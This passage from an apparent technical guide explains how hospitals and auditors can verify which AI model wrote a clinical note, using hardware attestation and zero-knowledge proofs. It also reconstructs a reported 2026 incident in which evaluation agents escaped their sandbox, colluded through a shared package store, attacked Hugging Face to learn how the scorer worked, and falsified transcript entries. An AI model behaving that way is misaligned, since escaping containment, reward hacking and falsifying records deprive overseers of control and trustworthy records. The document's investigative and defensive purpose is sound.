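6. Later, another protected area starts in order to serve users. It fetches the test attestation from the log, hashes the weights that the company loads, and stops if they are not the tested ones.
7. The user sends an encrypted request and receives the answer with an attestation that covers the model's hash, the request, the answer and the test score.

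The paper's text includes the score in the signature, but the published pseudocode for step 5 signs only the two hashes. If the pseudocode were implemented as written, an operator could publish a different score beside a genuine signature, so anyone who builds this should sign the score too.

Releasing only a single number also protects the weights from a dishonest test program. A score out of 500 has 501 possible values, so it can carry at most 9 bits, while the weights contain billions. Schnabl and colleagues admit that users may still extract some information about the model by sending it many prompts.

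The company can also compress its model inside a protected area before the test, which produces an attestation linking the full model to the compressed one. It may then test the compressed model and serve the full one. Schnabl and colleagues regard the compressed model's score as a valid approximation of the full model's, but a hospital should ask for a test of the version it will use.

### The prototype and its costs

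Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype on Amazon's Nitro system, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion weights. Nitro has no protected GPUs, so they ran the model on ordinary processors with its weights compressed to 4 bits. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three public tests: exam questions (MMLU), news articles to summarise (XSum), and user messages that may provoke toxic replies (ToxicChat).

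| | Protected area, 4-bit model | Same number of cores, no protection, 4-bit model | GPU, no protection, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to reference | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

With 500 questions, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so the small difference between the first two columns could easily be due to chance. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the GPU's higher exam score to the uncompressed weights and a higher limit on input length.

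Protection slowed the model by only about 10%, but it more than doubled the cost because the team had to rent an eight-core machine to give the protected area four cores. Using ordinary processors instead of a GPU raised the cost much more. By the prices in the paper's table, the protected version cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's text gives a ratio of 21.7, but that fits the unprotected processor.

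These costs are acceptable for an occasional test but not for daily use. A test of 500 consultations at 4,000 tokens each, or 2 million tokens in all, would cost $116 at the prototype's rates. It would take 12.6 days on one machine, but several machines could share the work. The hospital's 10,000 daily notes would cost $2,320 a day and need about 250 machines, while three unprotected GPUs could handle them for about $50 a day. A larger model would increase all of these costs.

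### What the hospital would get

Suppose an auditor records 500 mock consultations, some of which mention an allergy, and writes a program that checks the drafts for serious omissions. The program includes the vendor's standing prompt, so it tests the model with the instructions it will have in use. After the penicillin complaint, the patient's lawyer could compare two attestations:

```
TEST   1 September
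  model    6fa17c09…
  test     90bd2e71…
  result   481 of 500

NOTE   6 October
  model    6fa17c09…
  request  2b7e90c4…
  draft    7b90c3d4…
  result   481 of 500
```

The model hashes match, so the model that wrote the patient's draft is the one that scored 481. The lawyer learns this without seeing the weights or the test questions. The model company never sees the questions either, so it can't train its next version on them. The request and draft appear here as hashes, but in the design by Schnabl and colleagues the attestation contains the texts themselves, so the hospital would encrypt the stored attestation and put only its hash in the trail.

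Because the test is secret, its score is as hard for the hospital to interpret as the hash of software it has not seen. The hospital has to trust the auditor and the regulator that the test consultations resemble its own. It would learn little about omitted allergies from a score on a general exam such as MMLU. Even a well-designed test cannot establish that the patient's note is correct, since the attested model failed 19 of the 500 consultations and may have made the same kind of error in her note.

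The score also depends on the prompt. If the vendor has since replaced version 31 of its prompt with version 32, the model hashes still match, but nobody has tested the model with the new prompt. An investigator can detect this by comparing the prompt in the signed request with the one in the test program.

The vendor's software is another weak point because it sits between the hospital and the model company and could alter the transcript before the protected area receives it. The hospital can guard against this by running the vendor's software in a protected area too, or by comparing the signed request with its own copy of the recording.

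### Speed on current GPUs

Running the model on GPUs with confidential computing should cost far less than running it on the prototype's processors. Schnabl and colleagues expected an overhead "as small as 5×" but did not test it. With that overhead, processing the hospital's daily notes with the same small model would cost about $240, or 2.4 cents per note.

Cloud companies now make stronger claims. Lugani and Narjala (2026), in *Verifiable, private AI*, announced a preview of protected machines with NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs on Google Cloud and promised "minimal performance impact". They work for Google and give no figure, so a buyer should treat the promise as advertising until someone has measured the slowdown. The claim is plausible for a model that fits on one GPU. These machines encrypt data moving between the main processor and the GPU, and once the weights are loaded, that data is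 little more than the transcript and the draft. A model that constantly passes data between chips could slow down more.

The vendor can measure any extra delay by running a few hundred transcripts on the same type of machine with protection switched on and off. It should test at the busiest expected load, when a delay would affect the most clinicians.

### Trust in the chip maker

Attestation replaces trust in the model company with trust in whoever made the processor and manages its keys. A manufacturer that misused its keys, or anyone else who obtained them, could make any software appear genuine. According to the transparency framework, nobody has a scalable way to verify that a given chip matches its published design, so customers cannot inspect the chip as they would a program. CENSUS's *Challenging the boundaries of CC* studied Google Cloud machines with Intel processors and NVIDIA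 H100 GPUs. The main attestation steps worked as expected, but they depended on firmware that outsiders could not verify and on signatures that concentrated trust in the vendors.

One remedy is to require attestations from more than one manufacturer. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several kinds of hardware so that each party can later choose which attestation to believe. This makes a false result harder to produce but a leak more likely, because the weights and the test questions are now in several places. Suppose two systems each have a 5% chance of being broken, independently of each other:

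```
both broken, so both results can be forged    0.05 × 0.05  =  0.25%
at least one broken, so secrets can leak      1 − 0.95²    =  9.75%
```

A model company that cares mainly about its weights may therefore resist an arrangement that a hospital would prefer.

Some products that look independent are only partly so. Google Cloud customers can have Intel's Trust Authority check their attestations, so they no longer rely on Google to report on its own machines. But if the machine has an Intel processor, they rely on Intel both to make the hardware and to verify it.

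### Physical attacks

Anyone who obtains a processor's attestation key can sign a false measurement for software running on an ordinary machine, and it will pass the vendor's checks. In 2025, researchers published physical attacks that compromised some of these keys. Intel and AMD responded that their products were not designed to withstand attackers with that kind of access to the hardware. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, describes protection against sophisticated physical attacks as limited. It recommends adding enclosures that prevent or at least record tampering.

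The objection is serious because the company under suspicion may own the machines. It is weaker if the company rents them from a cloud provider that would gain nothing from helping it cheat, and the hospital can ask for such an arrangement in its contract. Apple takes further precautions with the servers it builds. It photographs the components at high resolution before sealing each server and switching on a tamper sensor. An outside observer monitors the checks when the server reaches the data center. Apple's request routing also keeps an attacker who controls one server from steering a particular person's data to that server.

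The protection needed depends on who might attack. A model company that wants to save a few cents per note has little reason to take processors apart. But when states want to verify each other's AI development, a government that controls the data center has the money and the motive for physical attacks. *AViD Workshop 2026* therefore describes attestation from inside that data center as insufficient on its own and proposes external measurements such as power consumption.

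A thief with a stolen key could also sign false attestations for old notes. Anchoring exposes these, as it does other forgeries, as long as the vendor added the real attestation to the trail on the day of the visit.

### Large models and many chips

The largest models don't fit on one GPU. A trillion weights at 16 bits each take up 2 terabytes, enough to fill 25 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Every chip that handles part of the model and every connection between those chips has to be protected. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues wrote that GPU confidential computing was limited to a single GPU. A year later, *AViD Workshop 2026* still described current implementations as generally impractical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes.

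Apple's servers deal with part of this problem by checking one another. Apple's security guide has a chapter on servers that validate other servers' attestations for the user's device, according to a July 2026 listing of the guide's contents by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to company documents. The device can then rely on a whole group of machines after checking only some of them itself, but a bug in the checking software would undermine the assurance for the entire group.

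Whether the hospital can get attestations depends on which model its vendor uses. A vendor that uses an open model small enough for one GPU can rent a protected machine and run the model itself. Google has released open-source software that sets up an encrypted connection to such a machine after checking its attestation. A vendor that rents a closed model has to wait for the model company to offer attestation. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that Anthropic has publicly committed to developing a prototype that would sign outputs so that others can attribute them to a specific set of weights. In the meantime, the vendor can ask for a contract clause requiring the model company to provide attestations once it offers them to any customer.

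## Checking which model ran with zero-knowledge proofs

Trusted hardware requires the hospital to trust the processor's manufacturer. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. The model company sends the proof, a file of numbers, along with the answer, and it could feasibly compute a valid proof only if the committed model gives that answer. Anyone can check the proof with ordinary software, without seeing the weights. The check relies on mathematical assumptions, which in some recent systems are mainly about the security of a hash function. The drawback is that proving an answer takes far more computing than producing it.

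### What exactly the company proves

Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim as a short equation:

```
y = F(W, x, r)

W   the weights, fixed by a published commitment
x   the full prompt
r   the seed for any random choices
y   the answer
F   the exact calculation, including every rounding step
```

Each letter prevents a kind of cheating. If the company chose the seed, it could try thousands and keep the answer it liked best, so in Sable the seed depends partly on a random number from the customer. F includes the rule for when the answer ends, because otherwise the company could cut a visit note off after three lines and still prove that the model wrote those lines.

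The prompt has to be complete. If the company secretly adds instructions before the transcript, its proof is for a different x and fails the check. Anyone checking a Sable proof therefore needs the vendor's standing prompt, so a vendor that treats that prompt as a trade secret would have to show it to at least an auditor.

The commitment fixes the weights but doesn't show which model they belong to. Anyone can recompute the commitment to an open model from the published weights. With a closed model, the hospital learns only that the weights behind the company's commitment produced the note, and those weights could still be worse than advertised.

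A proof also doesn't show when the calculation happened. The company could draft a note with a cheap model and run the committed model afterwards, but it could prove the note only if the committed model produced exactly the same text.

### Sumcheck with four weights

Most of a language model's computation is matrix multiplication, and every number in a matrix product is a sum of products. The sumcheck protocol lets an auditor check such a sum without adding it up. In this example, the model multiplies each of four inputs by a weight, and the company claims that the products add up to 31. The auditor knows the inputs but has only a commitment to the weights.

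The company splits each list into halves and blends them using a number t, so that t = 0 gives the first half and t = 1 gives the second. The weights 1, 2, 3, 5 become 1 + 2t and 2 + 3t, and the inputs 2, 1, 4, 3 become 2 + 2t and 1 + 2t. The company multiplies matching entries of the blended lists, adds the products, and sends the sum as a formula in t.

```
weights  1  2  3  5     inputs  2  1  4  3     claimed total 31

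round 1   formula  4 + 13t + 10t²
          check    t=0 gives 4, t=1 gives 27      4 + 27 = 31
          auditor picks t = 3                     formula gives 133
          weights are now 7 and 11, inputs 8 and 7

round 2   formula  56 + 25s − 4s²
          check    s=0 gives 56, s=1 gives 77     56 + 77 = 133
          auditor picks s = 2                     formula gives 90
          weight is now 15, input 6

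end       15 × 6 = 90
```

The auditor calculates the final input, 6, on its own. For the final weight, the company proves that its committed weights combine to give 15, revealing no more about them than the proof requires.

If the company claims a total of 32 instead, it has to send a false formula, such as 4 + 14t + 10t², whose values at t = 0 and t = 1 add up to 32. At t = 3, this formula gives 136 instead of the correct 133, so the company has to defend another false total in the next round. It might then send 56 + 28s − 4s², which passes the check but gives 96 at s = 2. The committed weights give 90, so the auditor rejects the claim. Two different formulas of this kind agree at no more than two values of t. Sable draws its challenges from about 2^124 possible numbers, so the company is very unlikely to get one where its false formula matches the true one.

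Doubling the length of the lists adds only one round, so a sum of 8,192 products takes 13 rounds. Combining rows and columns with random weights reduces an entire matrix product to one such sum. The company then works backwards through the model, from the answer to the prompt, because each layer's inputs are the previous layer's outputs.

In practice, no auditor has to be present. The company's software computes each challenge by hashing everything in the proof so far, so the company can't choose the challenge directly. But the company can start again in private if it dislikes the result, which matters for proofs that check only a sample.

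The last step needs a commitment that can be checked without all the weights, so the plain hash commitment from earlier would not work. Sable first encodes each list of weights as a list twice as long, so that the encodings of any two different lists differ in more than half their positions. It commits to the encoded lists with a Merkle tree, and the software then opens 153 random positions, which is enough to expose a company that tries to use other weights.

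### Table lookups

Some steps in a model, such as the exponentials that turn scores into probabilities, are not sums of products, and sumcheck handles them badly. The designers therefore publish a table of every permitted input and its rounded result, and the company proves that each pair it used is in the table.

A toy table might list 100 × e^(−x), rounded:

```
table             0 → 100     1 → 37     2 → 14     3 → 5
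pairs used        (1, 37)     (3, 5)     (1, 37)
count per row        0           2          0          1
```

The company commits to the pairs and the counts. A random multiplier, here 2, then turns each pair into a single number: (1, 37) becomes 1 + 2×37 = 75, and (3, 5) becomes 13. Finally, the check compares two sums at a random number Z:

```
1/(Z−75) + 1/(Z−13) + 1/(Z−75)  =  2/(Z−75) + 1/(Z−13)
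```

If the company had used the false pair (1, 40), the left side would contain 1/(Z−81). No row of the table produces that term, so the two sides would almost certainly differ.

Real systems do these calculations using remainders after division by a large prime, which could allow fraud. If the prime were 101, the totals 31 and 132 would look identical. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, and a model's intermediate sums come close to it, so the proof must also show that every value stays within set limits. These limits are easy to get wrong. When Solberg forged proofs for small test models, the software rejected two that it would have accepted if a single limit had been slightly looser in each case. One of these two forgeries changed every token the model generated. Even if the hospital trusts no company, it therefore has to trust that the checking software is correct.

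### Why proving costs more than computing

Xia and colleagues give four reasons why generating these proofs is slow. First, AI chips are built to multiply numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while proofs use whole numbers of 31 to 256 bits and exact remainders. Second, a proof has to account for every intermediate value, whereas ordinary software discards these values after using them. Third, the company has to encode and hash all of these values. Fourth, the values often don't fit in a GPU's memory, so the software must keep moving them in and out or recompute them.

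For 4,096 tokens, Sable commits to about 83 billion intermediate values, or 20 million per token, compared with the model's 32 billion weights. It also makes 108 billion table lookups.

### From zkLLM to Sable

In 2024, a system called zkLLM needed more than 13 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion weights had processed 2,048 tokens. Two systems from 2026 are much faster. The table's figures come from Solberg's comparison, except for the size of zkLLM's proof, which comes from Xia and colleagues.

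| | zkLLM | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 13 billion | 32 billion | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion |
| Tokens processed | 2,048 | 4,096 | 24 prompts of 1,024 |
| Proving time on one GPU | 803 s | 92.5 s | 223 s |
| Proof size | Under 200 kB | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 MB per prompt |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No | Yes |

Per weight and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM. Part of the gain comes from a newer GPU with 3.5 times as many cores, and part from leaving out the masking that would make the proof zero-knowledge. Computing a Sable proof takes about 50 times as long as computing the answer it covers, or about 90 times as long as computing that answer with ordinary fast serving software. The proof costs 6.4 cents at a GPU price of $2.50 an hour, and checking it takes 19 seconds on one processor core. Solberg, who works for Sable's developer,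 MoonMath.ai, made all these measurements himself, but the code is public and others can repeat the tests.

The company gets this speed by accepting a less accurate model. Sable can't prove a calculation whose rounding varies from one machine to the next, so it converts the model to whole numbers and fixes every rounding step. The company has to serve this converted model to its customers because the original model's answers would fail the check.

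On a standard collection of text, the converted model's first choice for the next token matched the original's at 86.3% of positions, compared with 95.5% and 93.9% for two common 8-bit versions of the same model. A different choice is often just as good, and test scores fell less, from 83.2% to 81.8% on exam questions and from 88.6% to 88.0% on mathematics problems. None of these tests involved visit notes. A note of several hundred tokens would probably differ somewhere from what the original would have written, so the hospital should test the converted model itself.

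### The hospital's daily bill

If every note takes 4,096 tokens, including the prompt and the transcript, Sable's figures give the following totals for one day:

| | All 10,000 notes | 1% sample |
|---|---|---|
| Proving cost | $640 | $6.40 |
| GPU time | 257 hours, or 11 GPUs running all day | 2.6 hours |
| Checking time on one core | 52 hours | 31 minutes |
| Size of the proofs | 1.4 TB | 14 GB |

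Proving four notes together would cut the cost to 4.4 cents per note, but Sable can do this only if the four prompts match in length and the four drafts do too.

As with re-running notes, the company must not learn which notes are sampled until it has anchored the day's records. The company can't produce a valid proof for a substituted note, so the contract should treat a missing proof as a failed check. Rounding causes no false alarms, because the converted model gives identical results on every machine.

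After the penicillin complaint, the company could also prove, even months later, that the model it claimed to use generated the patient's note, if someone has kept the weights, the prompt and the seed. That would show the company had not substituted another model, although the note would still be wrong.

These figures hold only for an open-weight model of about this size. Each proof reveals a small part of the encoded weights, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs are enough to reconstruct all of them. A company with a closed model that proved 10,000 notes a day would reveal all of its weights in less than two days. Proving only the 1% sample would reveal them in about six months.

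If the model is open, though, the hospital may not need a proof. Anyone with the weights and a suitable GPU can re-run the converted model and check that the output matches exactly, for about a fiftieth of the cost. A proof is worth the extra money when the people checking the output don't have such a GPU. For example, a patient's lawyer could check a proof years later with an ordinary computer, the transcript and the vendor's prompt.

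### FlashProve

FlashProve, from Anthropic, is designed to keep the weights secret. According to Solberg, Anthropic tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model far larger than Sable's, in a version compressed to 4 bits per weight. FlashProve also converts the model to whole numbers. The converted model's first choice of token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. Anthropic published no results on tests such as exam questions.

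The proof covers less than the hospital would want. By default, it checks only one token, the model's most likely next token after a 1,024-token text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but a token can pass even if the model would not have picked it. FlashProve does not check random choices of tokens or detect when the company has cut a reply short. The published tests also stop at 1,024 tokens, a quarter of the length of the hospital's notes in the calculation above.

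The speed in the table depends on batching. In a batch of 24, each prompt takes about 9 seconds, but *Maverick* (2026), a paper that shares the model's name, reports that a single prompt takes 58.8 seconds to prove and about 21 seconds to check. The company can use the same commitment for at most 688,127 batches before it has to make a new one, which takes about 39 minutes.

With the method in *Maverick*, the server only runs the model, and the customer's computer checks the matrix multiplications as the answer arrives. For a model with about 400 gigabytes of weights, the customer stores 3.3 gigabytes of data for these checks. This could suit a vendor that wants to monitor its supplier, though the tests used open models.

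### Proving only a sample of the work

Sable and FlashProve both require the company to serve a converted model. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a way to avoid this requirement. It is a preprint by one independent researcher, and others need to check its claims.

The company commits once to the weights and number formats it actually uses, and to any hidden prompts. It serves customers as usual while its software records the intermediate values of each answer. Afterwards it commits to this recording and proves that a random sample of the steps in the computation is correct. The check on each step starts from the recorded result of the previous one, so rounding errors don't build up, and it can allow for the small error that one step normally produces.

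If a share s of the steps is wrong, k random samples include at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − s)^k. With half the steps wrong, a handful of samples would normally be enough. Song uses 105 because the company can retry in private. The hash of the recording determines which steps the proof must cover, so the company can change one random number, hash again and get a new selection. It can repeat this until the selection happens to miss every wrong step. Song allows for 2^64 attempts:

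```
one attempt, s = 0.5, k = 105     missed with probability 0.5^105 = 2^−105
2^64 attempts                     at most 2^64 × 2^−105 = 2^−41
```

That is about one chance in 2 trillion. The samples come from three separate pools, one each for processing the input, generating the answer and choosing the tokens. A stricter threshold requires more samples from each pool, so the proof takes more computation.

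| Share of wrong steps that the proof must detect | Samples per pool | All three pools | Relative proving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 205 | 615 | 1.95 |
| 20% | 327 | 981 | 3.1 |
| 10% | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 |

If someone else supplies the random seed after the company has committed to the recording, the company can make fewer retries. Song then needs only 153 samples in total to meet a less demanding target of 2^−20.

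The proof guarantees nothing when the share of wrong work is below the threshold. Song warns that at the 50% setting, a company could skip just under half of the work in every answer, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. The formula suggests this is too pessimistic. If one wrong sample is enough to make a proof fail, 105 samples would almost never miss a 49% share of wrong work. But they would miss a 10% share about once in 64,000 attempts, and a company can easily make that many.

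Small changes are even easier to miss. Replacing three tokens in a note of 500 could turn an allergy into "no known allergies", and 105 samples would miss all three 53% of the time on the first attempt. Song explicitly leaves such tampering out of scope. The method is meant to catch companies trying to save money, which they do through large changes, such as sending a request to a cheaper model, that make nearly every step wrong. A full proof like Sable's would expose even one altered token.

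Song also describes how a company could skip much of the computing while the check counts few steps as wrong. The company sets the intermediate values for most of the prompt to zero partway through the model, so that every later step is consistent with the one before. Song estimates that this could avoid about 70% of the work of reading a prompt, with only about 4% counted as wrong. Song excludes this method as too exotic because its only purpose would be to fool this particular check, but a company that knows how its customers check might still use it.

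The prototype is far from practical. Proving an answer from a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds. Sable took about a fifth of that time for a model about 50 times larger. According to Song, the mathematical argument that this version of the proof hides the weights is also unfinished.

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) proposed a different sampling protocol in March. It replaces the full proof with lightweight checks, because full proofs can take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of weights. The protocol is faster but gives a weaker guarantee, since it checks only part of the computation.

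### Proofs about test results

The same methods can prove how well a model did on a test. The company commits to the weights, runs the test and proves the score without revealing the weights. A later proof for a particular note can refer to the same commitment, which links the note to the test. Attestable Audits makes this link with trusted hardware instead.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, add a rule about the order of events, so that the company can't train its model on the test:

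1. The auditor decides how to calculate the score and which scores are acceptable.
2. The company fixes the calculation and publishes a commitment to the weights.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test texts and send them to the company.
4. The company runs the committed model on them and sends the score with a proof.
5. The auditor checks the proof and accepts the model if the score is in the agreed range.

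The company sees the test texts in step 3, so the auditor, unlike one using Attestable Audits, needs new ones for the next version.

The score in this scheme comes from a single pass over texts that the auditor supplies. For example, the auditor could measure the probability the model assigns to a correct note that lists the penicillin allergy. This is easier to prove than a test in which the model writes 500 notes and a program checks them for omissions, but it is weaker evidence of how the assistant will perform. The score is also computed on a copy of the model that uses whole numbers, which may differ slightly from the model that customers use.

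The published times cover the model's main operations but not a complete proof. For 512 tokens, proving these operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for 13 billion. The auditor needed less than half a second to check each proof. At the larger model's rate, proving a test of 500 consultations at 4,000 tokens each would take one GPU about six days. A complete proof would take longer, but the company needs only one for each version of the model and can divide the work among several GPUs.

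The proof does not show how the company trained the model or on what data. Liang and colleagues leave this out because proving every step of training would take far too much computation.

### Re-running, trusted hardware and proofs compared

The three approaches differ most in what the checker needs. A *TOPLOC* fingerprint takes 258 bytes per 32 generated tokens, or 33 kilobytes for 4,096, which is thousands of times smaller than a Sable proof. But only someone with the model's weights can check it. The figures below are rough and come from models of different sizes.

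| | Re-running the model | Trusted hardware | Proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the hospital must trust | An auditor with access to the weights and transcripts | The chip maker and whoever inspected the software | No company, but the checking software must be correct |
| Cost for a note of 4,096 tokens | About 1 cent | 24 cents in the Attestable Audits prototype without GPUs, probably much less with them | 6.4 cents with Sable |
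| What stays secret | The auditor sees both weights and transcript | Weights from customers, and the transcript from the model company | Weights, if the proof is zero-knowledge. The model company still sees the transcript |
| What it shows | The text fits the model, within rounding error | An attested machine loaded these weights and this software | The committed weights give this answer to this prompt. A sampled proof shows only that large parts of the work were not wrong |

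## Reconstructing an incident from the records

Suppose a re-run has confirmed that version 4.2 of the model wrote the draft with the missing penicillin allergy. The hospital's safety officer still doesn't know why the allergy is missing or whether the same fault has affected other patients. She can work through the records in six steps:

1. Preserve the records before anyone repairs anything.
2. Fix the order and times of the events.
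3. Establish which versions and permissions were in force.
4. Trace causes backwards from the harm.
5. Test rival explanations.
6. State what the records cannot settle.

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard each step can be. OpenAI was using the ExploitGym task set to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. About 1,200 AI agents that should have worked in isolation exchanged messages through a shared store of software packages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. OpenAI published its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August. On the same day, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an outside account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR had sent two staff members to OpenAI's offices with a researcher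 from Redwood Research.

### Preserving the records

The officer first asks each company to keep its material, because the audio may be due for erasure within months and the model company may be about to retire version 4.2. She hashes every copy she receives so that she can later show what she worked from.

In the July incident, Hugging Face could reconstruct the attack from its own records, but identifying the agents responsible required OpenAI's records. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 events but could not tell which model was behind them, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 20 July, OpenAI connected its separate investigation to the attack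 when it found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files it had preserved from an outside storage account that its agents had used. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own response, and its records also contained the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

OpenAI did not copy the agents' message board until 20 July. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to the system that stored it, so they could have edited or deleted messages. METR saw no successful edit and thought a material change unlikely, but could not rule one out. If hashes of the board had been stored elsewhere each day, they would have exposed any later change to the messages they covered.

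### Who selected the evidence

OpenAI chose the period that METR could investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and supplied all the data. METR could ask for more but could not search OpenAI's systems itself.

The first set contained about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning text. OpenAI had found them by searching for signs of the intrusion, so METR could not tell from them how many agents had stayed out of it. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the message board. The two sets overlapped and totaled about 1,300 transcripts. The larger set still left out agents that never found the board, although OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. METR's finding that over 90% of agents joined the attack therefore applies only to 533 agents that were already active on the board.

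The copy of the board held 1.2 million entries, most of them fragments of files. METR pieced these together into about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages. To check whether any agents were missing from the transcripts, it drew 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that created each one. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim, because even if METR had traced all 100, up to 3% of the activity could still have come from missing agents.

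METR also concluded that its transcripts covered a little over 90% of the activity, since many had gaps. OpenAI said it had not redacted the transcripts, and METR noticed no sign of redaction. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's published report, but METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions except where noted.

### Fixing the timeline

The hospital, the vendor and the model company each have their own clock. If the model company's log records the model's answer at 09:59:10, after the clinician signed at 09:58:31, the officer should first suspect that the clocks disagree. Hashes help establish the order of events. The filing entry contains the draft's hash, so the draft must have existed before the entry, even if its timestamp is later.

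METR's transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. It estimated that the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers at around 16:00 on 11 July, and OpenAI's timeline gives 16:07. METR relied on the companies' timelines for some technical details, which weakens this agreement as evidence.

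The accounts also conflict in places. OpenAI says an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials on the morning of 10 July, while METR says it found two. An investigator should report such conflicts rather than quietly choose one version.

### Versions and permissions in force

METR attributed about 95% of the agents to an internal research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running without its usual safeguards against hacking. Individual agents were harder to identify because they chose their own names on the message board, and one accidentally impersonated another. METR therefore matched messages to transcripts instead of relying on the names.

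The investigator has to record what each component could do as well as what its designers intended. For example, OpenAI gave the agents access to the package store so that they could install software. The same access let them create folders, and they passed messages to other agents through the folder names.

For the penicillin note, the officer needs a record of the assistant's permissions on the day of the visit. If the assistant could read the chart's medication list but not its allergy list, the recording was its only source for the allergy. She would also check whether prompt version 31 was in use and whether the hospital had approved it.

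### Tracing causes backwards

Working backwards keeps the investigator from collecting everything that was unusual that day. She starts with the harm and asks at each step what had to happen first. The two August reports support a chain like this:

1. Agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July.
2. They had found leaked credentials and flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets.
3. They had reached the internet through the package store, which was supposed to keep them off it.
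4. They were looking for ways to cheat, often because their tasks had no legitimate solution.
5. Earlier training had rewarded similar behaviour.

The fourth step has statistical support. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents allowed to work longer were also more likely to join the board.

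The fifth step relies on OpenAI's own account. The company reviewed past training runs and found that agents had received rewards after breaking out of the intended limits of a task, and that this behaviour became more common as training went on. METR did not examine training during its six days at OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR had proposed before the investigation to ask whether misbehaviour could be traced to particular training runs, and had acknowledged that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

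The officer can follow the links in the trail back from the signed note to the stage where the allergy went missing. She should then examine the decisions that let the fault through, such as the choice of an automatic check that looks only for headings. She can stop once she reaches causes that somebody can change.

### Testing rival explanations

Early accounts said that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal answers. Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking in its datasets for answers that would let them pass the test, and OpenAI's August report also refers to stealing solutions. METR, however, concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that graded the tasks.

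METR had an AI system label the reasoning text of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The system labeled 97 agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in task solutions or records of earlier attempts. When it had to pick one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. METR had no time to check these labels closely and says the two motives were often hard to separate. Reasoning text may also omit what drove an action.

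The agents' existing abilities are better evidence. To pass a task, an agent had to submit a secret string, and within hours of the first messages the agents had worked out how to compute these strings, so they would have gained little by stealing them. Their reasoning text shows that they expected a second check on how they had obtained the string. OpenAI was not running that check, but because the agents expected it, information about the scorer would have been useful to them. The evidence therefore fits better with the agents looking for information about the scorer than with them looking for answers, though the latter explanation is incomplete rather than wrong.

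Experiments can distinguish between explanations when the records cannot. OpenAI reports that in preliminary tests, models were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products. The tests changed the instructions and software together, so the result doesn't show which one mattered. METR could not run its own version of the tests on the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident.

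The officer can run a cleaner experiment by changing one thing at a time. Suppose the vendor feeds the patient's transcript to the model 20 times with prompt version 30 and 20 times with version 31. If the allergy is missing from one draft with the old prompt and from 12 with the new one, the new prompt very probably caused the omission. One run of each would prove little because the model's output is partly random.

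### What the records could not settle

| Open question | Why it stayed open |
|---|---|
| Did agents alter the message board? | OpenAI copied it after they had gained administrator access |
| Did they falsify more transcripts than METR found? | Skilled falsification may leave no trace |
| What happened after 13 July? | OpenAI had set the limits of the inquiry |
| Why did many agents stop at once early on 12 July? | METR suspected an outside process but did not identify it |
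| Would the agents have done something worse? | The inquiry did not cover this |

The second question matters most to anyone who designs an audit trail. Agents found a way to make a transcript show a command or result that differed from the real one. METR found at least 96 transcripts with falsified entries, about 7% of the total, all apparently small tests. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless those logs were separate from the transcripts METR received.

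Hashing the transcripts would not have helped, because the agents falsified the entries before the software recorded them. The recorder has to run where the agents cannot access it, and the hospital can check the recorder's entries against the chart system's records.

### Searching structured records

An investigator's first searches go faster if the log entries have labelled fields. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested this with artificial logs of an agent's work, in which they had planted failures. In one scenario, a malicious instruction hidden in a document led the agent to take a destructive action. They tried to answer the same questions by searching the text of a plain log and by querying the fields of structured records.

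They measured precision, the share of the returned results that are correct.

| Question | Text search | Structured records |
|---|---|---|
| Which automatic check examined the destructive action? | 1 correct result out of 79 (0.013) | 1.0 |
| Had one agent delegated that action to another? | 1 correct result out of 13 (0.077) | 1.0 |

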